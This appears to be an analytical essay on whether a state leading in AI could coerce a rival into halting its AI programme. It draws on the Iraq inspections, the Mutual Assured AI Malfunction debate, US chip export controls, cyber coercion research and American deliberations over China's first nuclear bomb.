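Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. Then, in the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, with no inspectors present and few usable records. This brought Iraq closer to what the Council wanted, but nobody could confirm it. Iraq also kept lying about the past, and did not admit having made biological weapons until August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

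Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. Two months later their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council about gaps in Iraq's account. Iraq said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but had no convincing evidence. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Blix said that nobody could account for the anthrax or the bombs, but did not claim that they still existed. In March 2003 he estimated that the remaining work would take months, but the United States and its allies invaded that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

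Iraq was partly unable and partly unwilling to prove its case. Saddam told an American interrogator after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Iraq also had some reason to distrust the inspectors. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on the inspection teams. A rival state developing AI would have a similar worry, because a list of its data centres, with their power supplies and layouts, is also a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the locations found through verification could be used in later enforcement.

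A search that finds nothing is less reassuring if the rival has lied before. Suppose the leader believes with probability p that the rival has a hidden site, and a search would find such a site with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the leader should lower its probability to p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]. If d is 80 per cent, a leader that began at 50 per cent would drop to 17 per cent, while one that began at 90 per cent because it had caught the rival lying would drop only to 64 per cent.

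A rival that expects it might be punished by mistake has less reason to comply. In Schelling's model, the rival complies when q, the chance that continuing will bring the punishment X, exceeds 1/(1 + X). If f is the chance that the leader punishes a rival that has in fact complied, the condition becomes q > (1 + fX)/(1 + X). With X at 9 and f at one in ten, the minimum threat rises from 10 to 19 per cent, just below the 20 per cent ceiling in the earlier example. The ceiling would also fall, because punishing by mistake harms the leader too.

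An AI rival might end up in Iraq's position even if it had not lied. Private companies and resellers hold many of the chips, and the government may not know where all of them are. If the government declares 900,000 chips and the leader's export records show a million, it has to explain the difference, perhaps by tracking down chips that a bankrupt company sold years ago. Trained models would be even harder to account for, because they are files, and deleting one copy in front of inspectors doesn't prove that no others exist. A leader that wants the rival to be able to prove compliance would do better to make demands about chips and buildings than about models or knowledge.

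### Drawing the line ahead of the rival

The same limit can be a different kind of demand depending on how far the rival has got. Suppose the rival's largest training run so far has used 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁵ would require it to stop doing something it already does, while a limit of 10²⁷ would forbid only something it has not yet tried. The leader could announce the higher limit and wait, and the rival's government would not have to retreat in public.

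This advantage may be temporary. A rival whose training runs are growing will eventually reach the line, perhaps after building data centres that make sense only if it crosses. The leader will then be telling it to stop. Setting the line further ahead also leaves the rival free to gather the chips and staff it would need to cross quickly, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

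### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this sort is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They compare it with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAIM, a state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start by covertly interfering with its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI.

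Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence, and part of it fits the definition. Their main example of a forbidden act is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research fully autonomously. A state that has not started one can comply by never starting. But the laboratories that would start one are already operating and are approaching it gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that each new generation of models speeds up human AI researchers a little more, so a state could advance in small steps without giving its rival a clear occasion to act. To comply, that state would at some point have to stop work already under way.

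*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation and compares it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. If a state kept racing, others would sabotage its AI projects with growing severity to show that they were prepared to go further. This is compellence, and it is close to what George and Simons call a gradual turning of the screw. Under MAIM, states would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would require the target to do something new.

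MIRI finds this last idea circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but it is supposed to get them by threatening to punish a crossing it can't yet detect. It could instead make threats unconnected with dangerous AI, but MIRI expects the target to resist those as blackmail. MIRI also thinks the line comes too late. The step from permitted programming assistants to forbidden automated researchers may be short. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after its initial training.

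Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where the forbidden act is a missile launch, which is unmistakable and which the other side can see in time to respond. AI progress has no comparable event, and even a state that could watch a rival's entire programme might misjudge how dangerous it was. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM requires states to observe each other's progress more reliably than its authors admit.

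Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded to MAIM within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They worried about how such uncertainty would affect a crisis. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that a state would have no obvious threshold for attacking, and that its intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and a misreading could set off an attack. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

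Rehman and colleagues also object, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In Schelling's model, the rival complies only if q > 1/(1 + X), where q is the probability of sabotage and X is its extra loss from sabotage compared with complying, as a fraction of the programme's value. If the rival would lose only the programme, X is zero and q would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Even certain sabotage would then give the rival no reason to stop voluntarily. For the threat to work, the rival must stand to lose more than the programme. If X is a quarter, it will comply only when it expects sabotage with a probability above 80 per cent.

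Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a determined state refuses to stop. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might also choose slower, less dangerous methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to delay or redirect a programme, but it weakens the case that MAIM would bring about a halt, because they accept that a determined state might carry on.

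They also deny that the line is too vague or comes too late. They write that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage could show a state that it had gone too far.

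The comparison with cyberattacks covers only part of the problem. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, so the only ambiguity is how the United States would respond. With automated research, a state might be unsure whether the forbidden act had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that inspections could make the line clearer over time, and could support earlier lines if a recursion proved too fast. But that again raises MIRI's question of how to get the first inspection.

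In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down, which makes the chance of all three about 25 per cent. These figures are his personal judgements, and they don't carry over to an ultimatum from the leading state, which would have less immediate cause to fear defeat. He also thinks that any such arrangement would last only if each side could verify what the other was doing.

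Mazarr would rather the two powers promised not to attack each other's AI programmes and made themselves harder to hurt, partly by hiding and dispersing their data centres. That might reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would make any later agreement to halt much harder to check. MIRI instead proposes drawing the line at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of chips in large data centres, where monitoring by outsiders would be far more practical. But a rival with a frontier AI programme already has such data centres, so the leader would be asking it to give them up.

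## What an AI lead gives the leader to threaten with

The leader needs something to threaten a rival with to make it close data centres it has already built. The hypothetical ultimatum relied on chips and cyberattacks. An AI lead might also bring military superiority, or control over much of the wealth that AI creates. To bargain with any of these, the leader must also be able to stop the pressure when the rival complies, and it must already have the means of pressure when it makes its demand.

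| Source of leverage | Punishment or denial | Can the leader stop in return for compliance? | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Mostly denial | Yes, by granting licences | Yes, since 2022 |
| Access to AI models | Mostly punishment | Yes, within days | In part |
| Cyber operations against AI data centres | Mostly denial | It can hold off, but the rival can't confirm that it has given up its access | Unproven against a whole programme |
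| Conventional superiority gained through AI | Either | It can hold its fire, but keeps the superiority | Mostly a forecast |
| Exclusion from AI's economic benefits | Punishment | Yes, by opening trade | Mostly a forecast |

Chip controls are the clearest case of a government already using one of these on a large scale. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to the controls. Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying the aim was to "impair" China's ability to produce such technology at home.

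Supply controls work slowly. Chips the rival already owns keep running, so an embargo limits its next training runs more than its current ones. A ban on chipmaking equipment takes longer still, because it affects chips the rival's factories have yet to make. Such controls suit a ninety-day deadline poorly, since the rival would have to give in to avoid losses it might not feel for a year or more.

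Access to AI models is easier to cut off and restore. The rival's businesses would lose a useful service, and its researchers could no longer use the leader's systems to speed up their work, but the rival could continue training its own models. American policy restricts this access only in part. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 removed a control on exporting model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. But the same rule can require a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre if one of its customers supplies AI models to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

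Military advantage is a more speculative basis for threats. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-enabled weapons would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Nobody has shown that a state has such an advantage over a great power. A leader without that advantage can only warn that it will be much stronger later, which gives the rival a reason to hurry.

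Hendrycks and colleagues also think that AI chips may come to define a nation's economic power, because a country with more of them could run more AI workers. If so, a leader could shut its rival out of AI services and the trade that depends on them, and the rival would fall further behind each year. But a rival that is still running its own AI programme can produce substitutes for much of what the leader withholds. It would lose those substitutes if it halted, so the threat of exclusion is weakest when the leader needs it, before the rival has given in.

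### An embargo with no condition attached

An embargo can weaken a rival's AI programme without giving the rival any reason to stop it. Suppose the programme is worth 1 to the rival, and an embargo lowers that value by d and costs the rest of the rival's economy c. If the leader will lift the embargo once the rival stops, continuing is worth 1 − d − c and stopping is worth 0, so the rival does better to stop when d + c > 1. If the leader will keep the embargo whatever the rival does, stopping is worth −c. The rival then loses c either way, so it does better to stop only when d > 1, at which point the programme is no longer worth running.

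As an invented example, let the rival's gain from continuing, d, be 0.5 and its loss from the embargo, c, be 0.6. Under the conditional embargo, the rival loses 0.1 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so it stops. Under the unconditional one, it loses 0.1 by continuing and 0.6 by stopping, so it continues. The embargo does the same damage in both cases. A restriction with no stated condition for lifting it is therefore denial. It may slow or even ruin the programme, but the target gains nothing by complying and usually has no demand to comply with.

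American chip controls fit this description, including the rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, remote access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden sites, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take that many chips just over a year.

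The rule's stated purpose, as quoted by Holland & Knight, is to prevent certain foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US security and foreign policy. Its terms, which Holland & Knight and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describe in detail, include nothing that China could do to have the restrictions lifted. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. That exemption fits an effort to limit what Chinese companies can train better than an effort to hurt them until Beijing gives in.

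The rule looks more like compellence towards third countries than towards China. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, and American officials will consider how well each country enforces export controls when they decide. Unlike China, a data centre operator in Malaysia therefore faces a demand, a deadline and a penalty, with some prospect of relief if it complies.

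Washington sometimes trades access to chips for other things. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report published as President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen, notes that Trump often threatens or takes technology measures before such meetings. In December 2025 he approved sales of the H200 in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. A future administration could therefore make the controls conditional on a halt, and could do so privately. But it would have to want the halt more than the controls. A government that restricts chips partly to hold back China's armed forces would still have that reason to restrict them after Chinese laboratories stopped training.

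The leading state would also have to agree internally on what it wanted. The November rule followed an argument between the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* reports Trump as saying that one of them wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up". Beijing could reasonably be unsure which secretary would decide whether it had complied with a demand.

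### China's slow purchases of the H200

The H200 is Nvidia's second-tier AI chip and the most advanced that China may buy under licence. Beijing has restricted its companies' purchases of the chip, although a leader planning to threaten an embargo might expect the rival to buy as many as it could. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes a January instruction to companies to buy the chips only when "necessary". By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had yet to deliver any, and that the firms had pulled back after guidance from their government.

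In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips. Their combined total was less than 5 per cent of the more than 400,000 that they and Alibaba had won approval in January to buy, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By then China's planning agency was approving each purchase individually. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of "a paucity of orders". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported his remarks that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind.

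A threat to withhold the H200 has limited force against Beijing, which is already rationing the chip. Beijing reportedly feared that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities, because they have to pass through American territory before delivery so that Washington can collect its share. It also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. If it is willing to accept slower AI progress now to depend less on American chips later, the leader will have less to threaten with after each year of controls.

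A complete cut-off would probably still hurt China, since low orders do not show that it has no need of the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 each. According to a leaked transcript, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

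The November rule targets much of that rented computing, so it puts more pressure on China but leaves the leader with one less threat to make. The leader can bargain with a penalty it has already imposed only if it is prepared to remove it. A leader that wanted to compel a halt would have had more leverage if it had stated its condition first and restricted the rented chips only after China refused.

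### Secret weapons are hard to threaten with

Everyone can see a chip embargo, but many cyber capabilities work only as long as the target doesn't know about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities and describe the dilemma they create. A state that keeps one secret gets no political benefit from it. If the state claims to have the capability, the adversary may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the capability, the adversary may learn to counter it.

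In the 1960s, the United States had to choose whether to reveal that it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines harder to find. The Soviets did so after a spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of the capability.

States do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long suggest asking whether the capability is unique and how easily the adversary could respond. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration exposed Moscow's false account by revealing that it had been listening to Soviet air defence communications. The administration had other ways of gathering intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's later article on long peacetime rivalries, likewise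 finds that states are more likely to signal a capability if it could be duplicated and if they doubt that the adversary could respond.

A single flaw in the software of a rival's data centres would fail both tests. The leader might have only one, and the companies that run the data centres could probably fix it quickly. An AI lead could change this if the leader's systems found new flaws faster than the rival could repair old ones. The leader could then reveal one flaw and still have others. But the rival would have its own AI systems looking for the same flaws, and nobody outside the two governments could easily tell which side was ahead.

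A state can also take a middle course, showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of *Conceal or Reveal?*, recommends this approach. With aircraft it can work for years, because an air force that knows about stealth still has to invent a radar to defeat it. But a data centre operator that saw an unexplained failure could start looking for the cause the same day.

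An ultimatum makes the dilemma worse because it comes with a deadline. Green and Long are mainly concerned with deterrence, where a state may hint at a capability and never need to use it. A leader that threatens to disable data centres in ninety days has told the rival what to protect and how long it has to do so. Suppose the rival has a 1 per cent chance each day of finding and closing the leader's way in. The chance that it still works after ninety days is about 40 per cent. If the leader needs three ways in, each with the same independent risk of being closed, the chance that all three survive is below 7 per cent. Borghard and Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that a state wanting to retaliate may have no suitable cyber option, and that the effects are uncertain even if it has one.

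### What cyber coercion has achieved

Jensen, Valeriano and Maness (2017), in *Cyber Compellence*, reviewed how states used cyber operations to coerce adversaries between 2000 and 2014. They divided the operations into disruption, espionage and degradation, which damages the target's systems or capabilities. Disruption and espionage helped states harass their adversaries and gather intelligence, but produced no observable near-term change in the target's behaviour. The few cases in which cyber coercion won concessions usually involved the United States and often involved degradation.

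This record is poor, but the exceptions are the cases most like an attempt to stop a rival's AI training. The leader in such an attempt would use degradation, and would most likely be the United States. But the American successes may be partly due to the other pressure that Washington can apply at the same time. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) argues that cyber coercion is most likely to work as part of a broader package. It also warns against holding cyber coercion to too high a standard, because sanctions and bombing often fail to coerce too.

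Valeriano, Jensen and Maness developed their work into a 2018 book, *Cyber Strategy*. A hostile review, Comment Central's *cyber strategy the evolving character of power and coercion*, objects that the book compares cyber operations with coercion in other fields, including a 7 per cent success rate for terrorism, without admitting how controversial those figures are. The record is also incomplete in ways that researchers could not easily correct, since it cannot include operations that remain secret, and a government that gave in to a private cyber threat would have little reason to say so.

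Secrecy creates a more basic problem for coercion, because a target has to know that it is suffering for something it did and that the suffering will end if it stops. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, present a formal model of how hidden sabotage might still help coercion. Their main example is Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges from around 2008. Perhaps more than 20 per cent of the centrifuges were failing, about double the rate engineers might expect, while the instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian officials suspected bad parts or incompetence and dismissed scientists.

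In the model, sabotage of this kind makes the target less confident that its project will succeed, while open sanctions give it something to regain by stopping. Suppose, as a simplification, that success is worth 1 and sanctions impose a loss of 0.4 for as long as the project continues. A government that sees a 50 per cent chance of success expects to gain 0.1 and carries on. If unexplained failures lower its estimate to 30 per cent, it expects to lose 0.1 and stops. But if it suspects sabotage, it will blame the saboteur for some of the failures and its confidence will recover. In the extreme case, sabotage brings the attacker no benefit, but the attacker has to continue because the target expects sabotage and would take a sudden run of success as a sign that the project was going better than it is.

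A leader could try this against AI training, where a failed run may have many innocent causes. But it would be hard to combine with an ultimatum, because once the leader had threatened to attack the rival's data centres, the rival would suspect an attack whenever something went wrong.

### Whether cheap force is believable

Political scientists disagree about whether the leader's threat would be more convincing if it overcame these problems and could disable the rival's data centres at little expense and with no risk to its own forces. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States has struggled to coerce weak states partly because using force requires so little sacrifice from it. Since the later Cold War, it has reduced that sacrifice through a volunteer army, contractors, drones and precision bombing. A half-hearted government would also make a threat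 that required little sacrifice to issue and carry out, so the target learns nothing about how determined the United States is.

Her evidence includes a comparison of American threats in the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that this rests on only 19 cases, eleven from the Cold War and eight from later, and that the difference is not statistically significant. He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes:

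- In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supposedly made a nuclear threat that forced China to accept an armistice in Korea. He made it to India's prime minister, who denied passing it on, and there is no evidence that it reached Beijing.
- In 1970 the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were in Jordan. Their purpose was to deter the Soviet Union from intervening, and Syria withdrew because of breakdowns and Jordanian resistance.
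- In 1972 American bombers struck Hanoi and Haiphong shortly before North Vietnam signed a peace agreement. It had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had in any case carried out its threat.

Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser accepts that the three cases are ambiguous rather than clear failures. His correction removes the evidence for a decline, but samples of eleven and eight cases are also too small to show that the cost of force makes no difference.

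Sechser also objects on theoretical grounds that if force really were cheap for the United States, adversaries would have little reason to doubt that Washington would use it. He cites Amy Zegart's argument that drones make threats more credible because a state can keep using them at low cost. Pfundstein Chamberlain replies in effect that adversaries doubt American staying power. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both expected the Americans to do some bombing and then go home. Sechser thinks this shows that force was still too expensive. Air strikes were cheap, but defeating either leader might have required a long ground war, and in Libya President Obama publicly ruled out ground troops.

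Pfundstein Chamberlain's argument implies that if the leader could disable data centres with little sacrifice, the rival would expect the first attack but doubt that the leader cared enough to continue once the rival had rebuilt. Lonergan and Poznansky similarly argue that a target will see weak resolve if it thinks a government chose cyber operations to avoid a greater sacrifice. Sechser's argument implies that the rival would believe the threat, provided that attacks requiring little sacrifice were enough to keep its data centres shut. If the leader would eventually need a more demanding option, such as air strikes, the rival would focus more on whether the leader was willing to use it.

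Schelling's model supports Sechser on credibility. In the earlier example, the leader would lose 5 by carrying out its threat and could not profitably threaten more than a 20 per cent chance of punishment. If that loss fell to 0.5, the leader could profitably threaten certain punishment.

However, the leader also has to consider the rival's response, since even an operation that takes few resources to launch could do the leader great harm if a nuclear-armed rival retaliated. Even a threat that the rival fully believed might not produce a halt because, as with MAIM, sabotage might leave the rival no worse off than complying would. The rival might stop building new data centres, since the money would be wasted, but it would have little reason to switch off those it already had.

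## Whether the threat would be carried out: the United States and China's first bomb, 1953–1964

A leading state that could disable a rival's programme might still choose not to. The United States faced this choice in the early 1960s, when it had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons and China was building its first. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing, sabotage and a joint threat with the Soviet Union. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided in September 1964 to let China test its bomb.

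Neither president publicly told China to end its nuclear programme or face attack, so the case doesn't show how Beijing would have responded to an ultimatum. It is better evidence on whether a leader would carry out such a threat, because declassified papers record what American officials thought an attack would achieve and why they rejected it.

### Mao's decision

The nuclear threats that Washington did make concerned Korea and Taiwan. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration hinted that it might use nuclear weapons if the Korean War continued, although there is no evidence that Dulles's warning through India reached Beijing. In September 1954 China began shelling Quemoy, an island near its coast still held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. During the crisis, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets in a war, much as one would use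 a bullet. By a second crisis over Quemoy in 1958, the United States had nuclear weapons on Taiwan.

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during the first crisis. Drawing on John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb*, Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that he did not expect to neutralise American nuclear strength, but thought that even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. Mao was blunter with the Politburo in April 1956, as quoted by Burr (2014) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing."

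Eisenhower's remark about bullets can't have prompted the decision, because he made it two months later, in March 1955. The war in Korea and the American commitment to defend Taiwan came before the decision, and the 1958 crisis strengthened Mao's belief that he had been right. He might have wanted a bomb for prestige anyway, but American pressure over other disputes gave him a strong argument for one. If a state leading in AI used AI-enabled weapons to get its way over Taiwan, for example, it would give its rival a similar argument for continuing its AI programme.

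The Soviet Union at first supplied China with a research reactor, worked on plans for a plutonium complex and promised a sample bomb. The arrangement began to break down in June 1959, and Moscow ended its aid without delivering the sample or any of the complex's main components. Losing its main foreign supplier slowed China's programme, and its plutonium reactor fell years behind. However, China was also building a plant at Lanzhou to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb, and it tested its first bomb about five years after Soviet help began to decline.

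### Kennedy's search for a partner

One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the president expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA, John McCone, that Kennedy thought the United States should be ready to act unless the Chinese "agreed to desist". This could have become an ultimatum, but Washington did not deliver one. Later that month the diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy that if Moscow and Washington could agree on a nuclear test ban, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", threatening to destroy its facilities if necessary.

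The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a test ban. The list they delivered in April ranged from propaganda through blockade and air strikes to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. It also included inducements such as food aid, more trade and membership of international organisations. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, nevertheless called overt force unrealistic and pointed out that even if China signed under pressure, nothing guaranteed that it would keep its word. The Chiefs thought that joint action with Moscow stood the best chance. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, comment that the Chiefs did not grasp how deep the split between the two communist powers was, and so overrated Moscow's influence in Beijing.

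Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, a proposed NATO missile fleet that would have given West Germany a say in the use of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the fleet in exchange for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. In June, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, spoke of another idea, an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) takes this to mean a bombing and questions how anyone could have staged such an accident in the interior of China.

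Harriman went to Moscow in July to complete the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Historians still disagree about whether "action" meant a military strike. Whatever Kennedy meant, Khrushchev was not interested. He said that he could not isolate China while France also rejected the treaty, and that nuclear weapons would make Beijing more restrained. He could also hardly risk other communist governments learning that he was plotting with Washington against one of them.

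The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had told his advisers that its main purpose was to halt or delay China's bomb, but China denounced it as a fraud and refused to sign. As early as 1961, the chief of staff of China's army had said that a test ban would not "cheat" his country out of nuclear weapons. The treaty set no penalty for countries that stayed out, so China lost little by refusing.

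### Raids, bombers and a proposed warning

Planning continued after Khrushchev's refusal. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese facilities with conventional bombs. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and suggested sending commandos from Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their planes. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing by Cuban exiles. McCone and Chiang Ching-kuo agreed to set up a joint group to study such raids, but the group's work remains secret.

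McGeorge Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents that Burr and Richelson found show that there was serious planning. They can't show whether there was real intent, since armed forces plan for many operations that no president would order. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, so nobody can know what he would have decided.

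The proposal closest to a public threat came in September 1964. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and by then a senior State Department official, suggested that Rusk hint in a speech at preventive action against the Chinese sites. Robert Johnson, the department planner who had studied the Chinese programme most closely, objected. He argued that a warning would help China prepare for an attack, stir fears of war abroad and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. In an earlier study he had predicted that a warning would lead China to put air defences around its nuclear plants. An ultimatum backed by cyberattacks would also give the target a chance to strengthen its defences.

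On 15 September Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara met at the State Department. They preferred to let China test rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and would consider an attack only if fighting broke out for some other reason. McCone (1964) noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that Rusk did not much care when the test came, since he knew it was inevitable. The group still wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning or even a joint attack, and President Johnson agreed the same day. When Bundy saw Dobrynin ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it did not matter to either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

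### Why the United States held back

In April 1964, after consulting the Pentagon and the CIA, Robert Johnson had laid out most of the case against an attack in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*. He doubted that the United States knew where all the important sites were. It had spy planes and satellites over China, but its analysts had made several wrong guesses about what they saw.

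| Question | American estimate | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| What would the first bomb use? | Plutonium, as other countries' first bombs had | Highly enriched uranium |
| What was the plant at Baotou? | A plutonium reactor | A factory making nuclear fuel components and material for enrichment |
| Could Lanzhou enrich enough uranium? | No, it was too small and behind schedule | It was producing weapons-grade uranium by January 1964 |
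| When would China test? | After the end of 1964, according to an estimate in August | 16 October 1964 |

Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, saw a tower in satellite pictures of the test site and correctly argued that China would not have built it unless a test was near. But Robert Johnson's paper listed only Baotou and Lanzhou as known production sites. If American bombers had destroyed both in September, they would probably have been too late to prevent the first test, because workers at a third site, Jiuquan, had already assembled a complete test device in August. The attack might still have delayed later bombs.

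China would also have rebuilt. Robert Johnson thought that even a successful attack would set the programme back only four or five years. To do lasting damage, the United States would have had to destroy China's research laboratories and probably kill its nuclear scientists, and it could not locate the laboratories from aerial photographs. Johnson saw little that Washington could do in those years to stop China from starting again. Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again, against better defences.

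The danger of escalation was real but limited. Robert Johnson thought that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, but he considered Soviet military retaliation very unlikely if the United States used conventional bombs and hit only the nuclear plants. President Johnson had wider reasons for caution. He was trying to keep China out of the Vietnam War, and in the autumn of 1964 he was running for election as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater.

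Soviet participation would have made an attack less dangerous and easier to defend in public. Without it, Robert Johnson expected much of the world to see an attack as American aggression, and perhaps as an attempt by a white nation to keep non-white nations weak. He found no legal basis for an attack in arms control agreements. The existing proposals included no sanctions against countries that stayed out, and by the time anyone had negotiated stronger agreements, China would probably be an accepted nuclear power, as France already was.

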